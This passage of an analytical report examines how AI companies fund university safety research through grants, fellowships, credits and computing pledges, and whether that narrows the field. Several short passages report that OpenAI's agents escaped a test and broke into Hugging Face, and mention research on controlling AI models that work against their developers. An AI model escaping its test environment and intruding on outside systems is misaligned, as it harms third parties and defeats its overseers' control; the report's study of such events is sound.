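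Some centres come close to being company-sponsored AI safety centres. Amazon has a joint centre with the University of Southern California on secure and trusted machine learning, and IBM has a technology ethics laboratory with the University of Notre Dame. Whether either counts depends on how broadly one defines safety and how much of the budget the company supplies. Toyota's centre at Stanford works on cars and robots rather than general models. Santa Clara University's centre for applied AI, which focuses on how to use AI, was established in April 2026 with a personal gift from Debora Shoquist, an executive vice-president of the chip maker Nvidia (Santa Clara University, 2026).

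Philanthropists and governments have done more than AI companies to set up dedicated safety centres. Open Philanthropy backed the Berkeley centre in 2016, hoping that a well-funded unit at a major university would establish safety research within machine learning. In November 2026 New York State launched a centre at Binghamton University to test frontier systems independently (Daws, 2026, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*).

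AI companies may see little need to sponsor university centres because they can hire the researchers themselves. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company keeps most of its public-interest work in-house, including research on safety and interpretability, because that work also has commercial value. An in-house team can also study unreleased models without negotiating over secrecy.

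The comparison with tobacco and energy is weaker because AI has no single-company centres. No AI company is known to hold half the votes on the board of a university safety centre, as BP did at Berkeley, or to be able to close one by withdrawing its money. The comparison is stronger on selection, since AI companies still choose which institutions and researchers to support. A centre can also depend on a company that gives it no money. If foundations pay its staff but every experiment runs on one company's models, that company can stop the experiments.

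### The main arrangements

AI companies support university research through grants, fellowships, credits and computing power. The table includes one lapsed arrangement, Facebook's in Munich, and one laboratory outside the university system, because both help show what companies are willing to fund.

| Arrangement | Form | Topic | Who selects projects | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's NextGenAI (2025) | $50 million in grants, computing funds and model access | Mostly general use of AI | OpenAI and its partners; division of roles unclear | No announced end date |
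| OpenAI's Safety Fellowship (2026) | Stipends, computing power and mentors for individuals | AI safety | OpenAI selects the fellows | On 5 February 2027 |
| Google's grant to Cambridge (2023) | Unrestricted grant | Responsible AI, health, climate and other subjects | The centre, within agreed areas | After several years; exact term unclear |
| Facebook's grant to Munich (2019) | $7.5 million grant | AI ethics | The institute | After five years, around the start of 2024 |
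| Anthropic's AI for Science | Model credits | General science | Anthropic awards the credits | No announced end date |
| Nvidia's UK pledge (2026) | Computing power valued at $250 million | Safety and security of AI agents | Unclear | After five years; terms still open in October 2026 |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab (2026) | Up to £200 million in computing, credits, model access and support, plus £100 million of public money | Defence against biological threats | The lab, with a scientific advisory committee | No announced end date |

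### OpenAI's consortium and fellowship

OpenAI launched NextGenAI in March 2025 with $50 million for 13 universities or university systems, a children's hospital and a public library, or about $3.3 million each if shared equally. OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) gives nine examples of the work, from training in AI literacy at Texas A&M to the transcription of rare texts at Oxford's Bodleian Library. Only one example mentions alignment, that of researchers at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital who hoped to diagnose rare diseases faster and to align AI more closely with human values in medical decisions.

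University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* describes OpenAI's support for one member: grants for faculty, credits for the use of its models and money for high-performance computing. OpenAI also agreed to joint projects on "AI applications that broadly benefit society". That description could cover a safety project or almost any other kind.

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship focuses on safety, but it supports individuals rather than university centres. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a non-profit that supports AI safety research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Priority topics include safety evaluation, privacy, severe misuse and oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks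 on a user's behalf).

OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), by the end of the programme, which lasts less than five months. That is long enough to build a test of whether an agent ignores its instructions, but too short to find out whether people who rely on chatbots lose skills over several years. The timetable rules out some topics that the list of priorities would allow. Mentors can also influence the choice of problems, as Toyota's liaisons could at MIT.

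OpenAI announced its safety fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). The timing looks defensive, but the New Yorker report could at most explain why OpenAI announced the fellowship that day, because the company is unlikely to have designed the whole programme in a few hours.

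Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* describes a similar fellowship at Anthropic, which covers alignment, interpretability and security, and broader programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta. It notes that OpenAI gave no details of how the fellows' findings would affect decisions about its products.

### Google at Cambridge and Facebook in Munich

Google's grant to Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence looks more like traditional sponsorship. The university created the centre in July 2022, and Google became its first funding partner. The agreement, made public in December 2023, included an "unrestricted" grant for research and for doctoral students from under-represented groups, according to ITPro's *Google and the University of Cambridge deal looks to pioneer responsible AI*. The agreement focused on areas of shared interest,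 including robotics, healthcare, climate change, and AI ethics and safety.

An unrestricted grant leaves the choice of projects to the centre, but Google could still influence its work through Zoubin Ghahramani, who led the collaboration. Varsity reported that he was both a vice-president at Google DeepMind and a professor at Cambridge. Deva Ramanan held a similar dual appointment at Carnegie Mellon and Argo. Google may have supplied most of the centre's outside money at first, but the centre would not belong in the count of single-company safety centres, because safety is only one of its many subjects.

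The closest historical case is the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. In January 2019, *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (Quiñonero Candela, 2019) announced Facebook's initial grant of $7.5 million over five years. Christoph Lütge, the business ethics professor who led the institute, said its written terms left it "entirely free" to choose its research.

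Lütge also argued, in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*, that the institute would be under little pressure to please Facebook because the money would pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers rather than permanent professors. He had a point, since a university that creates permanent posts with temporary money has to find the salaries elsewhere when the money stops. But the institute would still need funds to keep hiring after five years, and calling the grant "initial" suggested that another might follow. The institute was already looking for other backers in 2019.

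The five years ended around the start of 2024. It is unclear whether Facebook, by then renamed Meta, provided more funding, or who supported the institute afterwards. The case shows that a technology company was willing to sponsor the founding of an ethics institute, but not how the institute's research changed when the first grant ran out.

### Credits and computing power

Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives credits to researchers at universities and non-profit institutions. Four Australian institutions joined it in April 2026, including the Australian National University (ANU). According to ANU (2026), a medical team there uses Claude to analyse genetic data and diagnose rare diseases, while the School of Computing is building Claude into its courses. Anthropic also donated 500,000 Australian dollars for the school's teaching. Neither the medical work nor the teaching is safety research,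 although the university calls Anthropic "an AI safety company". On the same occasion, the Australian government signed a separate agreement with Anthropic to cooperate on safety.

In October 2026 Nvidia pledged much more, $50 million of computing power a year for five years, to safety and security research in Britain. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, reported that most of it would go to the wider British safety community and the rest to Imperial College London and two laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London (UCL). At that point Nvidia had not signed any contracts, chosen the cloud companies that would supply the computing or settled the commercial terms. A week later Imperial had not said which of its projects or departments would benefit, according to Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research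 in UK*.

Nvidia's interests differ from those of OpenAI or Anthropic because it mainly sells chips. It has little to lose if a British researcher finds that a chatbot deceives its users, but it would lose more from research that supported limits on the computing power used to train AI. The planned work covers secure agents, the security of openly available models and defences against attack. All three matter for safety and would also make businesses more comfortable running AI agents on Nvidia's chips.

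The two laboratories appear to be the ones that UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, supports with up to £60 million. One was meant to create open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other to find ways for AI to learn without vast centralised computing. A large gift of computing power from the dominant chip maker makes both goals less urgent for the researchers who receive it. They could still use it well, for instance to check whether a method that needs little computing power works as safely as one that needs a lot.

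OpenAI and Anthropic made similar commitments to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab ten days after the reports of Nvidia's pledge. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. The lab will be an independent non-profit that works with universities, not a university centre. It will start by working on detecting biological threats early and developing vaccines and treatments.

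The AI biosecurity lab's work is partly safety research, because AI may make biological weapons easier to build and the lab will work on defences. But vaccines also protect people against natural epidemics, and developing one does not make an AI model safer. The government did not name a director, a site or a start date, or set a period for its £100 million in funding (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*).

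### How much of it is safety research

Nvidia's pledge has by far the largest headline value of any listed here for research on the safety of AI itself, but it is only a fifth of what Nvidia promised that month for research in Britain and the United States together. Five days before the British announcement, the company committed $1 billion over five years to American universities, quantum computing and government cloud providers.

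OpenAI's support for outside research leans further towards general use. In 2026 it announced at least $14.5 million for outside safety research: $7 million for the studies of young people and AI, and $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a pooled fund, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). That total excludes the Safety Fellowship and any contribution to the AI Safety Fund, another pooled fund. NextGenAI is more than three times as large as the total. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which governs the company, gave $40 million to a single cancer centre at the University of North Carolina, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026).

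In June 2026 Anthropic pledged $200 million to study AI's economic effects, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026). This is its biggest announced research fund. In October it committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Anthropic suggested that the new fund might make large donations to non-profits, and gave AI's effect on workers as one possible subject. Universities may benefit, but there is no sign yet of a large programme for safety research on campus.

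These figures suggest that AI companies offer university researchers more support for using AI than for studying its dangers. They don't measure a company's total spending on safety, since most of that work happens inside the company.

### How in-kind support differs from cash

Computing power and credits cannot pay salaries. The British government set aside £2 million for each of the two new public laboratories to hire at least ten doctoral students, according to DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. That is at most £200,000 a student, which Nvidia's computing could not replace. Of the biosecurity lab's headline £300 million, only the government's £100 million is certain to be available for staff, rent and laboratory equipment.

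A donor of computing power can influence how other people spend their money. Suppose each safety researcher can make good use of $100,000 of computing a year and costs another $100,000 to employ. Then 500 researchers would be needed to use Nvidia's $50 million a year, and someone else would have to spend $50 million a year to employ them. A public funder that wants the computers used therefore has a reason to hire people for the topics the gift covers.

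In-kind support also ties research to the donor's products. The British projects will use Nvidia's chips, its OpenShell software for running agents, and its Sentry security design. If those tools have a weakness, researchers who build on them may overlook it or find it hard to avoid. Claude credits work only on Claude, so a student who depends on them will learn a great deal about Claude and perhaps nothing about rival companies' models. By contrast, OpenAI let Michigan spend its computing money with a provider of the university's choice.

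Credits affect researchers' methods as well as their choice of model. They normally let a researcher send questions to a model and read its answers, but not examine the calculations inside it. That is enough to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. To find out how the model arrives at that advice, a researcher usually needs a model they can download and the computing power to run it. Researchers in a field with plentiful credits and little computing power will tend to do more studies of models' answers. Others may also be unable to repeat experiments on a model once the company retires it.

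Donated credits can cost an AI company less than their list price. Suppose a company donates credits with a list price of $1 million, and running the model costs it 40 cents per dollar of list price. If the university uses three-quarters of the credits before they expire, the company has spent $300,000, but the university may still report a $1 million donation.

The discount is smaller if the university would have paid for some of that use anyway. It shrinks even more when computing power is scarce and the company has to turn away paying customers. In that case, the credits in the example could cost it up to $750,000 in lost sales. Nvidia's costs are harder to estimate because it will fund access to computing that its cloud partners sell. Those partners run Nvidia chips, so some of the money could come back to Nvidia as new orders.

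A gift that costs the donor little may still be valuable to the researcher. If a project needs $750,000 of model use, credits are as useful as cash. The difference between credits and cash matters when universities or governments add them together, or when they decide how much gratitude and influence a donor has earned.

Companies can also withdraw credits faster than they can usually end a grant. BP took three years to wind down its support for biofuels research, and even the 60 days' notice in Carnegie Mellon's standard terms gives a professor some time to plan. But a company can suspend an account in a day over a suspected breach of its rules, a new security policy or a change of strategy. Unspent credits then become worthless, while cash already in the university's account can pay for something else.

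How much a student is harmed by losing access to a model depends on the research question. A student who uses Claude to sort medical records could probably switch to another model within weeks, but one who has spent two years measuring how Claude behaves under pressure couldn't substitute another and would have to drop the comparison or start again.

### Questions that need a company's help

The case for accepting in-kind support is strongest when universities cannot get the same resource any other way. They can buy ordinary access to released models, but even with a foundation grant they cannot buy access to a model that a company has not released.

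In biosecurity, companies block their public models from answering many questions about dangerous pathogens, which also hinders scientists working on defences. The British lab will get "trusted access" to OpenAI's most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has promised access too. Even with £200 million in cash, the lab could not have bought this access unless the companies had agreed to sell it.

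Computing power is easier to replace. Some safety experiments need a great deal of it, such as training a model to hide a goal and then testing whether researchers' methods can detect it. But a government or a foundation can rent computers for this, and so can a university with an unrestricted cash gift. Nvidia's pledge may make such experiments possible years earlier than public money would have, which could matter in a field that moves so fast. It does not give researchers anything that only Nvidia could provide, unless they study Nvidia's own chips and software.

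Access to unreleased models gives a company much more bargaining power than tied computing does. A university can refuse tied computing and look for cash instead, but if it refuses the company's terms for an unreleased model, it cannot study that model at all. Accepting the terms does not guarantee enough access either, as critics of OpenAI's November pilot told NPR.

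## The argument that company money narrows AI safety research

No AI company is known to dominate a university safety centre, so critics cannot rest their case on one sponsor's control, as Washburn did with the energy contracts. Their broader argument is that company money narrows the field as a whole. It has four premises:

1. AI companies rank safety problems differently from the public.
2. Their money changes what academics study.
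3. Other funders do not fill the gap.
4. The neglected problems matter.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. For example, if foundations paid for all the research that companies ignored, the companies' preferences would do little harm. Someone who thinks each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, should give all four together only a 41 per cent chance.

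### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on companies' priorities. It compares papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). Its sample comes from a search of a public research database for papers on language models and similar systems from January 2020 to March 2025, plus research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

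This gave 9,439 papers. A keyword search and then an OpenAI model picked out 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability. Using only their titles and abstracts, the model also sorted these into eight categories, including alignment, privacy, and ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues found that safety made up 16 per cent of companies' papers and 12 per cent of universities' papers, after dividing credit for joint papers among the authors' institutions. But companies concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly concern a model before its release. Universities did much more work on ethics and bias, including whether a model treats people differently by race or income.

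Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for words linked to high-stakes uses and to harms after release, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive". Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers matched. That gap is small, but it combines differences in both directions. The table gives their main counts per 1,000 papers.

| Search topic | Universities | Companies | Share of matching papers classed as safety research |
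|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 | 38% |
| Medicine | 15 | 6 | 26% |
| Finance | 10 | 6 | 18% |
| Factual and coding errors | 8 | 16 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 | 38% |

Companies published twice as often as universities on factual and coding errors, but only a third as often on misinformation. Commercial incentives could explain this, because paying customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact, but the people harmed by machine-written spam are usually not the company's customers.

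However, the company figure for misinformation is based on about eight papers. Universities would probably publish more on medicine in any case, because several of them have medical schools. Most of the papers on medicine and finance were not classed as safety research, so many probably describe uses of AI in hospitals and banks rather than harms.

The clearest gap appeared in both company and university research. The search found about 22 papers on how models influence people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Yet the chatbot company Character.ai already faced lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

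The method probably undercounts research on harms after release. Each paper could have only one category, so some papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, counted as alignment. Companies also fix user-reported faults without publishing anything about them, and the data end in March 2025. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write that the big companies concentrated "until very recently" on what models can do, but cite newer company research on how people use them.

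A more basic difficulty is that Strauss and colleagues compared companies with universities, not with the public. A direct test of the premise would ask a representative sample of the public to rank the same list of problems. Strauss and colleagues also treat lawsuits as a guide to which harms need urgent study, but people can usually sue only after an identifiable harm, so lawsuits are little help in identifying dangers that have not yet materialised.

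### Why companies might be right

Companies may rank problems differently because they know more. They hold records of users' conversations, safety incident reports and internal test results. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Someone ranking problems by the lawsuits of 2025 would have put that kind of failure far down the list.

Companies also share the public's interest in avoiding a disaster, which could kill their staff and customers and destroy their business. This is a good reason to expect them to study catastrophic failures, but a weaker reason to expect them to study harms that fall mostly on other people. Suppose one fault would cost a company $100 million in lost sales and everyone else another $100 million, while a second would cost the company $10 million and everyone else $500 million. The company would fix the first fault before the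 second, although the second does more than twice as much damage in total.

Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' priorities partly on commercial incentives and partly on a philosophy that puts existential risk first, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. They suggest this philosophy reached universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. But that centre's main early funder was a philanthropic grant-maker. If company researchers work on alignment because they believe it matters most, replacing their employers' grants with money from a foundation that shares this belief would change the research agenda little.

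### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Even if companies prefer different problems, their grants narrow the field only if academics would otherwise have studied something else. Additionality is the extent to which funding leads researchers to do work they would not otherwise have done.

Additionality, meaning whether funding produces research that would not otherwise have happened, is hard to judge from a list of grants. Suppose a professor plans to use a public grant to test whether AI models deceive their users. A company then offers to pay for those tests, and the professor spends the public grant on a study of children who confide in chatbots. The company's money has in effect added the study of children, although the published papers will list the company as the funder of the deception tests.

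Industrial selection makes this more likely, because a company that funds people whose work already suits it will often pay for work they would have done anyway. The money can still matter if it lets them do more of that work or take on more students.

The best estimate of how much funding it takes to redirect scientists comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied competitions in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million each for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children.

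Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, compares applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose odds of getting a grant differed, owing to NIH budget limits unrelated to their work. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH wanted. The money therefore changed both how much they published and what they studied, but these effects faded after four to five years.

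Myers then estimated how much money it would take for a scientist to change direction, based on the money on offer in each competition, how similar the competition was to the scientist's earlier work and whether the scientist entered. By this estimate, a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30 per cent, which is more than NIH pays under any of its common grants. In an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that a "qualitatively small" change would take an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding.

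The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that scientists were more likely to enter a competition that closely matched their past research, and that this similarity mattered much more than money. The effect of similarity was about 100 times larger for the closest 1 per cent of matches than for a match at the 80th percentile. Large programmes also have a limited effect on published research. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) found that European Union and NIH programmes changed the projects they funded more than they changed the resulting papers.

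Given these findings, an ordinary company grant is unlikely to make an established professor change subjects. OpenAI's NextGenAI programme, for instance, offers an average of about $3.3 million per institution, less than Myers's estimate for a single scientist.

Redirecting AI researchers may take less money, though, because a computer scientist who changes topic may need only a new dataset, whereas a biologist may need a new laboratory. Doctoral students have hardly any earlier work to abandon. Myers also measured only the effect of money, and companies can offer access to models that nobody else can provide. If companies are changing the AI safety agenda, the effect should therefore appear first in students' topics and in which research groups grow, rather than in professors switching fields.

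### Papers that companies paid for

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and their colleagues looked for signs of company influence in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They used the acknowledgements to identify who had funded the papers. Companies funded 0.6 per cent of the papers in 1998, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded about five times as many papers as companies did between 2018 and 2022.

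In those years, 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of unfunded papers. Company-funded papers also cited more recent work and were more insular, meaning they tended to cite one another, although the difference in insularity was only about 2 per cent.

Frequent citation could spread a sponsor's preferred topics if students take up whatever is widely cited, much as newcomers copied productive researchers in Holman and Bruner's simulation. But company-funded papers may also be cited often because companies choose researchers who are already prominent. These papers might cite more recent work because companies fund fast-moving subjects, since more than half of the papers they funded were about language processing or computer vision.

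Wang (2026), in *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, found a similar concentration in the sponsorship of academic conferences. Between 2015 and 2024, company sponsorship grew enormously at machine learning and computer vision conferences, while theoretical computer science attracted fewer different sponsors than before. Companies may have sponsored conferences where they could recruit useful people, so this is evidence of their interests rather than of any change they caused.

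None of this evidence isolates the effect of a sponsored centre. A funding acknowledgement looks the same whether a company paid for most of the authors' centre or gave one author a small gift. Gnewuch and Ruas did not separate safety research from other AI research, and their data stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Myers studied individual scientists who competed for government grants. A centre that depends on one company might respond more strongly than either study suggests, because its director has more to lose.

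Companies can also influence academics without funding them. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers, and that Google DeepMind's papers had more citations than those of the top four universities combined. Academics who want to work on widely discussed topics may therefore follow the companies' agenda.

### Who else pays

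Philanthropists now give far more to AI safety than companies are known to give to outside researchers. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

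The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from Manifund, a non-profit that runs a grant-making platform, estimates what 13 funders will give this year. It also describes company and government programmes outside that list, including AI Forge, which the US agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run together. Britain's AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund that AI developers started with philanthropic partners.

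| Type | Funder or programme | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | 2026 |
| Philanthropy | Eleven smaller funders | About $600 million, with some double counting | 2026 |
| Philanthropy tied to a company | OpenAI Foundation | About $250 million | 2026 |
| Government | AI Forge | About $1.5 million for each award | One year |
| Mixed | Alignment Project | £27 million for research, with 60 awards so far | Since July 2025 |
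| Mixed | AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Since late 2023, now winding down |
| Company | Nvidia's British pledge | $50 million a year in computing power | Five years |
| Company | OpenAI's outside safety research | At least $14.5 million, including its share of the Alignment Project | Announced in 2026 |
| Company | Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies | $5 million | Announced in September 2026 |

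The three company programmes total about $70 million for a year, even if OpenAI and Mercor spend all their money in that year. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than 14 times as much. It would still commit far more than the companies if OpenAI and Anthropic also delivered all their credits for Britain's new biosecurity laboratory in a single year.

These totals seem to contradict the claim that other funders do not fill the gap, but the philanthropic figures include training, policy work and new organisations as well as research, and much of the money goes to non-profits rather than universities. Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research, expects to give about $20 million to AI safety in 2026, which is much closer to the scale of the company programmes.

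Philanthropists pay for some work that a company might not choose to fund. Coefficient Giving granted about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI models that may be working against their developers. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Redwood's chief scientist then spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers, investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended this role for philanthropy, saying that governments move more slowly and, of the AI companies, that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

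The topics funders choose matter as much as the amounts they give. Coefficient Giving's new programme for founders automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, according to Manifund. AI Forge pays for research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, which overlaps heavily with what companies already do. A researcher who wants to study chatbot addiction could therefore find little help from Coefficient Giving, the biggest safety funder. Meanwhile, OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the findings, is offering grants for research on teenagers.

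Manifund's list probably understates the alternatives for such a researcher, because it covers funders who see themselves as part of the AI safety field. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation, which paid for Strauss and colleagues' work, are not among the 13 it names. Testing this premise fairly would require adding up grants by topic across all foundations and government agencies, whether or not they use the word "safety".

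### Philanthropy that depends on AI wealth

Philanthropic money may also become less separate from company money. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. TNW reports that giving away 10 per cent a year would release $37 billion for all causes, not just AI safety. The forecast assumed that both companies would sell shares to the public, and Anthropic has since done so.

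Founders and employees who give away their shares can choose causes that their company would not. But they may still agree with it about which problems matter, and the value of their gifts depends on its success. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter would have guessed more than 10 per cent. A fall of that size would cut Ransohoff's figure of $37 billion a year to $7.4 billion.

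Chen suspects that older donors are exposed too, including Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. TNW concludes that a crash would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. Whether the case would grow stronger depends on what caused the crash. A serious accident would make safety research more urgent, but a long halt in technical progress might make it less so.

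Some funders are at least formally independent of the companies. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to give about $100 million this year, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Most of the money in Manifund's list currently comes from fortunes made outside the leading AI companies, so dependence on company money is still largely a forecast.

### Which problems are neglected

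People disagree about which gaps matter. Those who put catastrophic risks first argue that a powerful AI system beyond human control could do irreparable damage, so researchers have to work on the problem in advance. *Project Tailwind* (2026), Coefficient Giving's programme for founders, warns of "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

Those who put present harms first reply that AI already affects medical triage, hiring and credit scores, and that researchers can measure and help correct these effects now. Strauss and colleagues contrast such harms with "speculative future dangers". The Hugging Face break-in weakens that contrast, because agents still being tested did damage in the real world.

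People worried about present harms may think there is too much alignment research and too little on addiction or bias, while those worried about catastrophe may welcome the alignment research but want more work that threatens the companies' business. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives priority to speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. A company trying to release its next model quickly has little commercial reason to fund a study of speed limits.

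Both groups could be right about what companies leave out. They disagree about how to spend the next dollar, and the best use of it depends on how much researchers would learn from one more study as well as on how bad the harm is. Someone who fears deceptive AI more than chatbot addiction could still prefer to fund the first large study of addiction rather than the hundredth test for deception.

Experts may also be less divided than this suggests. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 32 of them in technical fields, and asked them to rate four possible harms. The researchers put both a present harm (biased decisions) and a future one (human extinction) in the higher-risk group. Technical, social and governance researchers largely agreed on how serious the harms were.

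They differed more on how to study them. Technical researchers placed less value on research with human participants, which includes interviews, surveys and experiments. Such research is also expensive. One researcher had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. A funder that judges research by the number of papers could get at least 300 computational papers for the price of that study.

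Company money is only one possible reason for this neglect. On average, the researchers rated lack of time as a bigger barrier to human research than lack of funding. Some students said their supervisors discouraged such research. One student, whose adviser was interested mainly in improving benchmark scores, tried to fit social questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research.

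### How researchers see industry's role

Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 of the researchers, several of whom distrusted company research. A manager at a non-profit said that companies have a business incentive to make their models look extremely robust, and that people defer to the companies because they employ the best scientists. The one interviewee who worked in industry also worried about the influence of commercial incentives.

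The researchers interviewed also wanted what companies have, especially skilled researchers and data on how large numbers of people use AI. One thought that companies doing risky research should become "more academic" rather than rely on internal tests. Another saw prejudice against universities, because some people in AI safety believe that much of the good research has come from outside traditional universities. On the whole, the interviewees favoured closer collaboration between universities and companies, despite their doubts.

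The study by Bo and colleagues is useful evidence of what researchers believe, but it does little to show that company grants have changed what anyone studies. They asked mainly about research with human participants, which they all do. They recruited mostly through one conference, about 71 per cent of those surveyed worked in universities, and the people who volunteered for interviews probably already favoured research with human participants. Their finding that technical researchers undervalue this research may still be right, and they argue that a more representative sample would have shown a larger gap.

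### A natural experiment

The argument shows that companies publish little on some serious harms and that the largest safety philanthropist does not aim to make up the difference, but it does not show that company money caused academics to neglect those harms. Universities also published almost nothing on chatbot addiction, and they might have published no more without the companies.

Researchers could test that link if a company suddenly withdrew its university funding for reasons unrelated to anyone's research. They would compare laboratories that had depended on the company with similar ones that had not, and record the topics of their papers for several years before and after the withdrawal. They would need to count the papers on each topic as well as calculate its share of the total. Suppose the dependent laboratories published 100 safety papers a year before the company left, 20 of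 them on harms after release, and 70 a year afterwards, 21 of them on such harms. The share would have risen from 20 to 30 per cent, almost entirely because papers on other topics had fallen from 80 to 49.

If company money had been drawing people away from studying harms after release, the number of papers on those harms should rise well above 20 as those people returned to the subject, and the increase should be larger than at the other laboratories. Some people would lose their jobs instead, so it would help to follow individuals as well as laboratories. The study should last at least five years, since the effects Myers measured took four to five years to fade.

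The argument would be easier to test if a large company changed strategy, as BP did when it gave up most of its biofuels research, while the rest of the industry kept spending. Researchers would need records of how much each laboratory had received from the company before it withdrew. A general crash in AI shares would be a poor test, because philanthropists might cut their grants at the same time. The closure of the AI Safety Fund is probably too small a change, since the fund has distributed little more than $10 million over three years.

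## Arrangements meant to protect independence

Nobody has yet measured how much AI companies' money changes university safety research, but universities still have to decide whether to take it. They can accept the money with safeguards, refuse it, or seek other funding. Each option addresses only some of the problems a sponsor can cause, and each has drawbacks.

| Arrangement | Problems it addresses | What it leaves open | Main cost |
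|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Agenda and exit, both partly | The fund's general subject | Time spent on failed applications |
| Academic majority and outside peer review | Agenda | The subject of the contract | Some sponsors walk away; unusual ideas fare badly |
| Firm right to publish | Publication | Questions nobody studied | Companies may share fewer secrets |
| Money reserved for students | Exit | Agenda, findings and publication | A slower start |
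| Disclosure | Findings, partly | Studies that never began | Staff time and some lost donors |
| Refusal | All four, for the refused company | Dependence on other funders | Lost research, data and student places |
| Public funding | Agenda and findings | Political priorities; access to unreleased models | Public money and researchers' time |
| Philanthropy | Agenda and findings, both partly | Donors' own views and shareholdings | Gains forgone if donors sell shares early |

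### Pooled funds

In a pooled fund, several donors contribute and a separate body awards the money. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and public research funders in Britain and Canada. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, which brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

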